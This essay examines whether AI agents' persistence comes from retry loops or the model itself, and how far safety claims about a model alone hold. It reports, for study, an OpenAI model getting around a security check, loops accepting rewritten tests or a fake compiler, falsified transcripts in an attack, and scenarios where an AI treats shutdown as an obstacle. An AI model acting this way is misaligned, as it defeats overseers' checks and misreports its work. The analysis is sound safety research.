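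A longer time to abandonment isn't always better. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) had people and models play a game in which they could stay with a goal or switch to a more promising one. It calculated how much better switching had to be than staying before a player was equally likely to do either. For an ideal player this value is zero, and a negative value means switching too early. GPT-5 chose its next goal as well as people did, but it stayed too long with the current one and completed fewer goals on average. The proposed test could score decisions to stop in a similar way, since the tester knows which tasks can still be completed and what resources each further attempt uses.

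## Is tenacity less dangerous outside the model?

A tester who finds that a loop supplies most of an agent's tenacity knows what to change to make the agent try harder or give up sooner. The tester still doesn't know whether the agent is any safer as a result. If two agents work equally hard at the same harmful task, the one that would stop as soon as somebody closed a program seems less worrying.

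Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started a long argument about this with a short online post in November 2023. Language models at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

### Why long tasks might require wanting

Soares argues that long tasks keep running into unforeseen problems, and that a system that turned to something new each time would seldom reach its target. To succeed reliably, it has to notice what went wrong, find a way past it and return to the same target. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but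 they might begin to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

The definition is close to Nagel's criteria for goal-directed systems, persistence and plasticity. Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system need not end up wanting what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and then they invented birth control. Similarly, training an AI on long tasks might make it good at removing obstacles in general but leave it pursuing the wrong target. A developer who then tried to shut it down would be another obstacle to that target.

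### Asking for one step at a time

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that language models already met this definition and that meeting it was not what made an AI dangerous. A model asked how to achieve some result will suggest methods, and will suggest others if those fail. With suitable tools, it will often achieve the result. But its user can redirect it with a different prompt, whereas arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend heavily on people being unable to control or test for what an AI wants. Christiano called Soares's position a "semantic motte and bailey", meaning that Soares used a bold claim to reach his conclusion but defended a modest one when challenged.

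He proposed a way to tell the two apart. Suppose a system is good at finding the action that produces the most of some outcome X, and its user then asks about a different outcome, Y. If the system keeps steering towards X, it wants X in a sense worth worrying about. If it turns to Y with equal skill, that suggests it is only good at predicting the results of actions.

Christiano expected that a system trained to earn high reward in many settings would be particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably went with it, so he was not arguing that models would stay harmless. He and Soares both expected future systems to do more wanting, but Christiano thought this would come from the training rather than from the length of the tasks.

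One commenter answered the critics by citing an earlier remark by Soares. Soares had argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a long task in advance, even for a game of chess, because events can turn out in too many ways. A question-answering system asked for such a plan could reply that it has none, run out of memory, suggest having another reasoner handle events as they happen, or request each new observation and give only the next action. In the last case, Soares said, people have to make the question-answering system itself safe, even if they call it an "oracle".

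That last arrangement is the agent loop. Another comment accepted the arrangement but disputed its implications. It gave the example of a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how useful it looks. A model trained on these ratings might aim only to get a good rating for the current hour, but the project would still move forward because the reviewer keeps the long-term goal in mind. The comment acknowledged that such training might produce worse results than training on the final outcome.

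Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, compared such a system to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. People wrote the prompts and scaffolds of 2023 by hand, understood why they worked, and could read the agent's intermediate goals in its text, so an agent's persistence was no reason to suspect it of hidden aims. Greenblatt thought it plausible that this would last, but that it would end if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that.

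### Drawing the box

A chess program can plan brilliantly and still do nothing to stop anyone from overturning the board. One commenter concluded that either chess programs don't want to win, in which case a system can plan without wanting anything, or knowing that a system wants something in Soares's sense tells us nothing about how it will behave in the real world.

A calculator is a tool by itself, but someone could build it into a larger machine that pursues a goal. Whether an observer sees a tool or an agent then depends on which parts the observer counts as the system. A comment defending Soares applied this idea to language models. The model might not want anything by itself, even if the model and its scaffold together do. People prefer systems that get past obstacles with less help, so they keep giving those systems more freedom to act. This could eventually produce a dangerous system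 even if nobody trained a network with goals of its own.

The commenter was trying to state the other side's case fairly but didn't believe it, and ended by saying that strong forces would interrupt the process and that there were many ways out of it with models of this kind.

The argument is still a good one as far as it goes. Anyone harmed by a system is harmed by all of it, and learning that the model at its centre had no wishes doesn't help them. But somebody who wants to prevent the harm needs to look at the parts separately to see which one to remove. In the date program example, the model alone gives up over leap years, but it keeps going when run with `/goal`, which a person can turn off by pressing a key.

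### Goals in plain English

Long before this exchange, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would need to want anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, a model that theorists first developed as an idealisation of human decision-makers. He starts from what AI systems do, which he describes in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from the same month, as performing tasks, or providing services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so automating it would improve services and eventually produce a comprehensive range of them. No part of that process has to be a single agent with a single aim. The report, as quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that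 they are a natural or necessary engine of progress.

On this picture, one service could find the fault in the date program, another could write the repair, and the tests could determine whether the repair is accepted. Only the person who ordered the work would care about dates. Drexler describes his framework as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. The prescriptive part has an obvious weakness, because some buyers want an agent that they can tell to make money and then leave alone, rather than a service.

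The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more specific case for tenacity outside the model in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. By evening the whole town is discussing his chances. His goal came from text in a file that anyone could have opened and read.

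Older AI agents got their goals by being trained to maximise a score, and the score was often subtly wrong. In one boat-racing game, developers gave an agent points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets forever. Another agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When its developers moved it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a language agent would avoid both mistakes, because its user can write "try to win the race" and it can reason that spare keys are useless. They also think that if it started to plan something dangerous, the plan would be stored as text, so even a weaker AI could find it and disable the agent.

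To show how much this might matter, they use four steps from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that humanity loses control of an AI with general human abilities. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have occurred. The last two columns give two readings of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that language agents make some of the steps much less likely.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
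|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

These reductions are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that the text in the files reliably reveals and governs what the agent does. Suppose there is a one in five chance that this assumption is wrong, and that the risk would then return to Carlsmith's 10%. Even with the large reductions, the total risk would be about 2%, forty times the 0.05% in the table, and nearly all of it would come from the chance that the assumption is wrong.

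### How far the text can be trusted

A goal file's meaning depends on how the scaffold uses it. One reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagined an agent whose program did the opposite of every stored instruction, so anyone who read only the file would get the goal backwards. Nobody is likely to build that, but a retry loop also puts a verifier between the file and the outcome. Telling an agent in English to write a compiler avoids the boat's problem of pursuing a number instead of the intended goal, but the problem returns once a loop keeps whichever version passes the most tests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, such a loop kept a fake compiler and discarded a real one, even though the English instruction was correct throughout.

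There can also be more text than anyone can read. METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, some of which contained falsified entries. In a related result, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because of a bias in the prompt, without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of this result but were not strongly swayed by it, partly because the researchers had planted the bias themselves.

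They also considered whether a future model might have goals of its own and slip them into an agent's plans, such as a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They thought this would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its network also doesn't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

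The point about notes still holds, but the claim that the model doesn't know its role is much less plausible now. A coding agent's input lists the tools that its outputs will operate, and the model could hardly use them otherwise. A reader of *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, a version of the paper that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini entered in an essay competition, could find no discussion of language agents comparable to Christiano's earlier work on a similar design. Christiano had worried about attacks on the model at the centre of that design and had proposed defences with significant drawbacks.

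Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest two precautions. Developers could leave the model at about the level of GPT-4 and improve its memory and its access to the world, or they could have a model of that level check a stronger one's plans and block any that looked dangerous. Developers have since improved the models and the scaffolds together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly expected this, warning that money would go to agents trained by reinforcement learning if those outperformed language agents. The two kinds of agent have since partly merged, because companies now apply reinforcement learning to the models inside language agents.

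### What a loop lacks

The strongest argument for supplying tenacity from outside the model is that a person can stop the work more easily at short notice. This is because a loop only repeats. Huntley's one-line program can't detect that somebody is about to close it, and it can't try another way to continue if they do. The ability to get round obstacles lies mostly in the model, even when the loop determines how often the model gets to use it.

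The same simplicity means that a loop can't assess whether it should stop. A person at the keyboard or a capable model may notice that the task has become pointless or that the agent has started to do damage. A loop without a verifier continues regardless, and one with a verifier checks only the conditions its author included. The model in each session, or a person who happens to look, has to catch anything the author forgot. An off switch is also of little use when nobody is watching, as with Anthropic's scheduled routines.

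Anyone who can write one line of code can also build a retry loop, and so could an agent with permission to run programs. Rules that relied on controlling loops would therefore have to reach a great many people, whereas strong models have few developers, and a government can at least contact all of them.

Tenacity supplied from outside may also end up inside the model, though training in a loop does not necessarily put it there. In the earlier example, a model that tried another edit after a failure earned 0.3 on average and a model that stopped earned nothing, so training favoured continuing. If a loop restarts the model after each stop, and the restarted session does equally well, stopping also earns 0.3 and training no longer favours continuing. The model could then learn to rely on being restarted. But a developer could collect the successful runs, delete the messages that told the model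 to carry on, and train the next model to imitate what remains. That model would learn to continue without the loop. Developers have a commercial reason to do something like this, since customers dislike typing "keep going", and OpenAI has already trained a model for long-running tasks.

### Taking the loop away

The effect of removing a retry loop depends on where the tenacity comes from and where the goal comes from, and these can have different sources. The table assumes the agent can still use its tools within a session.

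| | Tenacity from the loop | Tenacity from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal from the operator's text | Work stops when the session ends, often at the first serious obstacle | Work continues until the model finishes or the session's budget runs out, though new instructions can redirect it |
| Goal from the model itself | The model drops its goal at an obstacle, but may take it up again whenever a program calls it | The model pursues its goal past obstacles in any session, whatever the instructions |

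Deliberate misuse belongs in the top row. A readable goal and a known operator count in favour of outside tenacity in other cases, but they help little here. The operator knows the goal but may keep the only full statement of it on a private computer, and the same person controls the off switch.

Without a retry loop, a malicious operator can still restart the model by hand, so removing the loop mainly slows them down. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 95% chance of succeeding at least once requires about 300 attempts, or five hours at one restart a minute. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, it would take about 500 hours, which would discourage most people. Removing the loop therefore hinders the operator most when the model is weak. But the operator can write another loop in a minute, so the removal only lasts if someone else can enforce it, such as a company that limits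 how often each customer may call its model.

The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that anything that makes AI easier to direct also makes it easier to misuse, and that language agents would therefore probably do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should count only the harms and benefits that depend on AI being easier to direct. Yum weighs harms such as surveillance and cyberattacks against benefits such as cancer detection, but most of these would come with better AI even if it were no easier to direct. Yum also omits a catastrophic loss of control from the harms, and his examples of misaligned AI are harmless, such as translation software that garbles a name.

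The modest reductions in the earlier table lower the risk of losing control from 10% to 1.9%. If a catastrophe through misuse would be equally bad, language agents do net harm only if they raise the chance of one by more than about eight percentage points. For somebody who puts the initial risk of losing control at 1%, the same proportional reduction lowers it by only 0.8 points, so a much smaller rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse would cancel the benefit. Kirk-Giannini agrees that the trade-off may be difficult, and neither philosopher has measured the rise in that risk.

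An honest operator with a badly stated goal also belongs in the top row, but the off switch is much more useful here because the operator would want to use it. Suppose the developer of the date program asks for all twelve tests to pass and forgets to forbid changes to the tests. In each session the model has a 2% chance of repairing the program and a 1% chance of rewriting the failing test so that it passes. A loop that runs until the tests pass will end with the rewritten test a third of the time, because 3% of sessions end the loop and 1% do so by rewriting the test. The loop will report success whether the model repaired the program or rewrote the test.

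Without the loop, the session usually ends with the problem unsolved and a message to the developer, who may realise on reading it that the request was careless. Each stop gives a person a chance to reconsider, and the loop removes those chances along with the inconvenience of stopping. Readable text helps only if somebody rereads it looking for the mistake, and the person who made the mistake is not especially likely to do that. A turn limit would keep some of the stops.

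If the model itself is tenacious, removing the retry loop helps less, because the model can try one forbidden route after another in a single session. OpenAI's persistent model did roughly this when it published its work on GitHub. The goal came from the benchmark's instructions, which anybody could have read beforehand, while the persistence came largely from the model. The case therefore doesn't closely match either side's preferred example.

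Soares worries most about models with aims of their own, which belong in the bottom row. Changing the goal file does not remove such an aim, and neither does deleting one user's loop, because the same network answers everyone else's calls. But a model does nothing between calls, and if it also gives up easily, it may pursue its own aim for a step or two and then drop it.

A loop built for an innocent purpose could then supply the tenacity that the model lacks. If the model does something harmful for its own ends in one session out of a thousand, a thousand restarts on an ordinary job give a 63% chance that this happens at least once, since the loop restarts the model whichever goal the last session served. Removing the loop lowers the risk here. So does clearing the notes that pass from one session to the next, because a longer scheme would then have to start again each time. A tenacious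 model with a large enough session could carry out such a scheme without the loop or the notes, so keeping the tenacity outside the model matters more in this case than in any of the others.

### Disputes about the word and disputes about the world

Some of the 2023 argument was about the word "wanting". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who largely sided with Soares, thought that models in suitable scaffolds already wanted things to some degree. He agreed that models would be very safe if they wanted only what their prompts specified and people could see and control those wants, but he would still call this wanting. He preferred to settle first whether doing long tasks goes along with wanting, and then ask whether people could control the wants. A critic then suggested warning more plainly that language-model agents already want things, that they will become more capable, and that it would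 be frightening if their wants conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo replied that he was already making almost exactly that pitch.

Soares had written that success at long tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model, in its usual scaffold, tended to stop and ask questions. A critic can count this as a long task done without a model that wants anything, and Soares can answer that the system wanted a compiler. They apply "want" to different things, and both descriptions fit the same events, so the compiler isn't evidence for one over the other.

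Another commenter tried to turn the dispute into a bet. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, they gave an 85% chance that AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it, since most agency would come from scaffolds that prompted for it. Others replied that the whole disagreement was about "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure. The commenter offered to let people judge the bet and to leave it unresolved if the result was ambiguous. That seems reasonable, though a bet on the meaning of "tool-like" could easily have ended unresolved.

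Christiano's question about X and Y, by contrast, is about the world, and a tester can investigate it by replacing a model's task description. When Qiu and colleagues did something similar, LLaDA nearly always kept preferring the same action. Taken literally, Christiano's test suggests that LLaDA keeps its own goal, but it was more likely repeating whatever was in its recent record. The test should also require the model to keep finding *new* ways to reach the old goal after the instructions change.

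Developers can also investigate how much of an agent's persistence comes from reinforcement learning, but outsiders mostly lack the records to do so. Greenblatt said reinforcement learning would undo his argument, and OpenAI's persistent model suggests that the change he described is at least under way.

Whether a tenacious system treats the people trying to stop it as obstacles is also a factual question. One commenter doubted that it must, because people take up and drop many goals without defending them, much as a business that makes apple pies can close when pies stop being profitable. Another replied that the owner still wants money after the pies are gone, and that this deeper goal is the kind to worry about. OpenAI's model needed no deeper goal to get around a security check, since it was only trying to solve the problem it had been set. With a different prompt it might well have pursued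 something else, as Christiano would expect. But people had put the check there on purpose, and the model treated it as an obstacle, as Soares had predicted.

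## What can a safety claim about a model alone establish?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model without knowing which loops, verifiers and operators its customers will add, and it usually supports that decision with claims about the model alone. "This model cannot do X" is a claim about ability, and "this model does not push past obstacles" is a claim about persistence. Both may be true when a tester runs the model by itself, but tenacity supplied from outside the model weakens them in different ways.

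Suppose a harmful task has three obstacles. The model can get past all of them, but at each one it tries only 10% of the time and otherwise stops. A single session then completes the task about once in a thousand runs. If a loop restarts the model after every stop, and each session saves its progress in files, the system finishes in 28 sessions on average. A claim that the model stops at an obstacle nine times out of ten would be accurate, but the stopping protects people only as long as nobody restarts the model.

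A claim about a model's persistence can still hold when a loop retries the task if the model stops for a reason that applies equally in every new session, such as treating a locked account as a limit to respect. The tester then has to establish the probability that a single attempt crosses that limit.

A claim about ability also comes down to a probability per attempt, and no number of failed trials can prove that it is zero.

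### Fifty failures in fifty trials

The 95% upper bound on *p*, the chance of success per independent trial, is the value at which the probability of *N* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

If a model fails all 50 of 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8%. A model with a higher success rate would fail 50 times in a row less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. At a success rate of 5.8% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 99.75% chance of producing at least one success. A model that failed every trial could therefore still be almost certain to succeed at least once in a system that makes twice as many attempts as the test did.

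| Trials, all failures | Upper bound per attempt | Risk over 10 attempts at that bound | Over 100 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 99.75% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% | 99.75% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 58,404 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

These risks are worst cases, not estimates. After 50 failures, a tester who initially thought every value of *p* equally likely would expect a 66% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. A tester with good reasons to think the task far beyond the model would expect a much lower chance, but those reasons come from outside the 50 trials.

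To show that the risk of a success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the tester needs more than 58,000 trials without a success. At any scale, the tester needs about 58 such trials for each attempt the claim covers. If trials and attempts cost the same, the tester must spend about 58 times as much as the attacker. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so testing enough to cover that many attempts would cost over a million dollars.

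Testing the steps of a task separately takes far fewer trials than testing the whole task. Suppose success requires three independent steps, and the model fails all 299 trials of each when the tester supplies everything else it needs. The upper bound on its success rate for each step is then 1% at 95% confidence, so a single attempt at the whole task has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. (Confidence that all three bounds hold at once is somewhat below 95%.) But multiplying the bounds assumes that every new attempt starts from the beginning. If a loop saves each completed step, a model at those bounds needs about 300 attempts on average instead of a million.

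### Forecasting a deployment from a small test

Counting successes and failures discards information about how close each failure came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than were tested.

They call the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. One wording of a dangerous request might get an answer once in 1,000 tries and another once in 50. If *n* users each send one query, the chance that at least one of them gets the behaviour is

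1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the repetition formula with a separate probability for each query. A few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small test will probably miss them.

Jones and colleagues found that these high values grow in a fairly regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. To forecast, they transform each probability to −log(−log *p*) and fit a straight line through the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect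 a straight line on that scale.

They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. To avoid sampling each query many times, they usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query came that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50.

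A second experiment came closer to the problem of unknown scaffolds. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company uses to turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst of these prompts. When no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad action, the forecast probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it has tools.

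The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, with the same kind of queries. They also assumed that nobody changes their approach after seeing a failure, which may be roughly true of a crowd of users who don't know one another but isn't true of a determined operator or a loop that reads notes from its last session. The straight line is also an assumption about how the rarest cases behave, and Singh and Singh proved that a limited number of trials per task cannot verify it in general.

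### Can safety be a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety claims about a model alone are misdirected, because whether an output is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, looks like any other email. The harm is in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. To be certain of refusing every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

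Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the same problem and proposes that the system check who is asking. A user with verified credentials, such as a post at a research institute, could receive answers about advanced virology that other users could not. This moves the decision from the model to the software around it.

Retry loops also hide context from the model. In the 700th session, the model receives a request and some files, and may have no sign that 699 earlier sessions failed. The company hosting the model can see all 700. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judging an account afterwards, from hundreds of queries, is easier than judging each query as it arrives. They want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, as email scanners are.

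Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mostly to misuse, and they allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Since they think any model can be misused, they want red teams, whose testers act as attackers, to find out what attackers could now do, perhaps by building more powerful attack software than developers usually test. A developer has little reason to do this well, because it might have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that can be used for attacks. They therefore want outsiders to lead the work.

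Cullen O'Keefe replied to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of their points but objected to ruling out model-level safety measures. He argued that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which requires judgement in each case.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where someone can determine whether an AI is safe, and O'Keefe asks where someone can make it safer. Suppose training lowers a model's chance of completing a harmful task from 1% to 0.01% per attempt. The chance of success in 100 attempts then falls from 63% to 1% in every scaffold, provided the training works equally well in all of them. Changing the model alone has therefore made it safer. But an operator who can make 10,000 attempts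 still has a 63% chance of success, so nobody can call the model safe without specifying a number of attempts.

*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, reaches a compatible conclusion. It recommends combining controls on the training data, on the trained network, and on the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions, because each type fails in its own way when used alone.

### A motor without a car

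Safety engineers have long had to decide what they can establish about a component before they know where it will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for safety work on general AI models and "downstream" for traditional safety work, which studies a product where it is used. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable way to switch off its autonomy in a factory, where maintenance staff are most at risk.

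Car makers have a standard that lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", meaning a part whose final use is unknown. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that might drive a single wheel, a pair of wheels or a whole axle. The analysis had to cover every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its users keep inventing new ones.

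They also doubt a common argument for releasing a model, that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. The evidence comes partly from attempts to make the model do harm, so it depends on the skill of the people trying. They find it unclear how strong the argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works. In traditional safety engineering, a target might be at most one dangerous failure in a million operations. Showing that by counting failures alone would take about three million trials without a dangerous failure.

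A retry loop is also open to common mode failure, in which two safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. If the same model does the work and judges the result, it may accept its own mistakes. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about using one AI to check another, and suggest that the checker would need to be a different model with different training data.

One proposal is to divide a safety case into linked parts. One part would argue that the general model has certain abilities, limits and safeguards, and another would argue that a particular system built on it is safe in a particular setting. A claim about the model alone can then serve as evidence for the system's safety case, provided it states the test conditions.

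### What the rules ask developers to state

In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, though they can also comply by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect in August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

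The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models, not systems. But its opening principles recognise that developers should consider the software into which others may put the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. The detailed measures turn this into several duties for companies that sign:

| Subject | What the developer undertakes to do |
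|---|---|
| Elicitation | Report how it brought out the model's abilities, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of them |
| Scaffolds | Explain its assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into systems |
| Limits of the claim | List the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold |
| Reopening the claim | Update its report if new tools, more computing power per task or new uses seriously weaken those reasons |

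A developer that relied on single-session tests would therefore have to reassess the model if customers began running it in loops for weeks and this seriously changed the risk. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to the public. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

The measures let the developer set the size of the safety margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". As the table of trials showed, a margin that is ample for ten attempts can be useless for a thousand. A developer could discuss elicitation at length in its report without giving readers enough information to work out how many attempts its conclusion covers.

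The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model below the state of the art may pose large-scale risks because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is harmless just because a stronger one exists.

McDermid and colleagues examined early versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, which both companies have since revised. Both frameworks began with the model. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose a heightened risk without further safeguards, in areas such as cyberattacks and the ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. OpenAI tested models before release for four categories of catastrophic risk. McDermid and colleagues found that both frameworks contained little about where and how people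 would use the models.

For some dangerous abilities, Google DeepMind planned a safety case for keeping the number of incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues object that any number above zero seems highly undesirable when the harms are this severe. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, even if it prevents the harm. In a retry loop, a blocked attempt would then serve as a warning about the next one.

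### METR's assessment of one model

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, gives more of these conditions than most. METR concluded that further development along the same lines was unlikely over the next six months to produce either an AI that made researchers more than ten times as fast or one that could obtain computers and money for itself and keep running despite efforts to stop it.

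The main evidence was the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR also reported how this changed under other assumptions:

| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both of these changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
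| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | under 1 hour |
| Best result by any agent on each task | about 10 hours |

The model had up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever allowed, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest. This is good evidence that a longer single attempt would not have helped much, though it doesn't show what many separate attempts would have achieved.

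The ten-hour figure at the bottom of the table is more relevant to that question. METR calculated it by taking the best result on each task from any agent it had tested. It warned that luck and cheating biased the figure upwards, and that no real agent with one attempt per task would come close. But a system that makes many attempts and has a good verifier can keep its lucky results. Repeated attempts by one model would probably gain less than this mixture of agents, but the difference between under three hours and ten suggests how much the restriction to one attempt might matter.

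METR also tried two software projects that would take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each. Five failures put an upper bound of 45% on the chance of success per attempt, but three of the five used an earlier version of the model. The final version failed only two attempts at each project, which gives a bound of 78%. METR rightly did not base its conclusion on these trials, but a reader who saw only "failed every attempt" might give them too much weight.

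METR projected the trend in time horizons forward to a worst case of about 13 hours for April 2026, and used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. It argued that agents below this limit would not be reliable enough for either of the dangers it considered. The limit refers to a single attempt. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time has a 52% chance of completing it at least once in seven independent attempts.

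METR had a good reason to care about reliability when considering an AI trying to survive on its own. Such an AI would face police and fraud investigators, so a failed attempt could end the whole effort. Failed attempts at AI research mostly use up computing power. For that case, METR argued that people would still have to review the code, and that this alone would take too much of their time to allow a tenfold acceleration. METR would have to reconsider this argument if automatic tests could reliably replace most of the human review.

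METR relied on OpenAI for several facts it could not check. For example, OpenAI stated that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR listed these assurances in a table along with the assumptions that depended on them, so a reader can see which parts of the argument would fail if an assurance were false. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

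### What a system-level assessment would contain

An assessment of a system can use the same tests as an assessment of a model, but it also has to describe what happens after a failure:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attempt budget, across all accounts and copies | The same chance per attempt can mean almost no risk or near certainty |
| Verifier, and how often it accepts a wrong result | A good one lets the system keep rare successes, and a bad one hides failures |
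| Memory between attempts | Saved progress makes separate trials a poor guide to later attempts |
| Who or what can restart the system | A session limit has little effect if an agent or user can open another session |
| Whether anyone notices failures, and how soon | Detection can end the attempts long before the budget runs out |
| What would reopen the assessment | A new scaffold, tool, price or verifier may invalidate the numbers |

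Suppose a model has failed all 3,000 independent trials of a harmful task, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% on its chance of success per attempt. This establishes very little about the risk if users have unlimited attempts. If the host limits each account to 50 attempts, the risk from a user with one account is below 5%. But someone with 20 accounts can make 1,000 attempts, which raises the upper bound to 63%.

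Detecting failures may reduce risk more than limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting somebody who permanently shuts the system down. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts then has only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding, even with no limit on attempts. To support a claim of 1% risk over 1,000 attempts by testing the model alone, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a success. The same evidence can therefore support a much stronger claim about the system than about the model alone, as long as the people running the system keep the alerts working.

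Anyone can run a downloadable model without the limit or the alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to watch queries as a possible safety advantage of models that stay on their developers' own computers. The developer of a downloadable model has to depend much more on what it can establish about the model alone, even though the evidence there is weakest.

### Scaffolds that nobody foresaw

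A developer could fairly object that it can't test its model with scaffolds that don't exist yet. Developers could have tried something like Huntley's one-line loop, but few would have foreseen the message board that OpenAI's agents used to organise themselves. McDermid and colleagues had similar trouble covering all the ways to fit one motor to a car.

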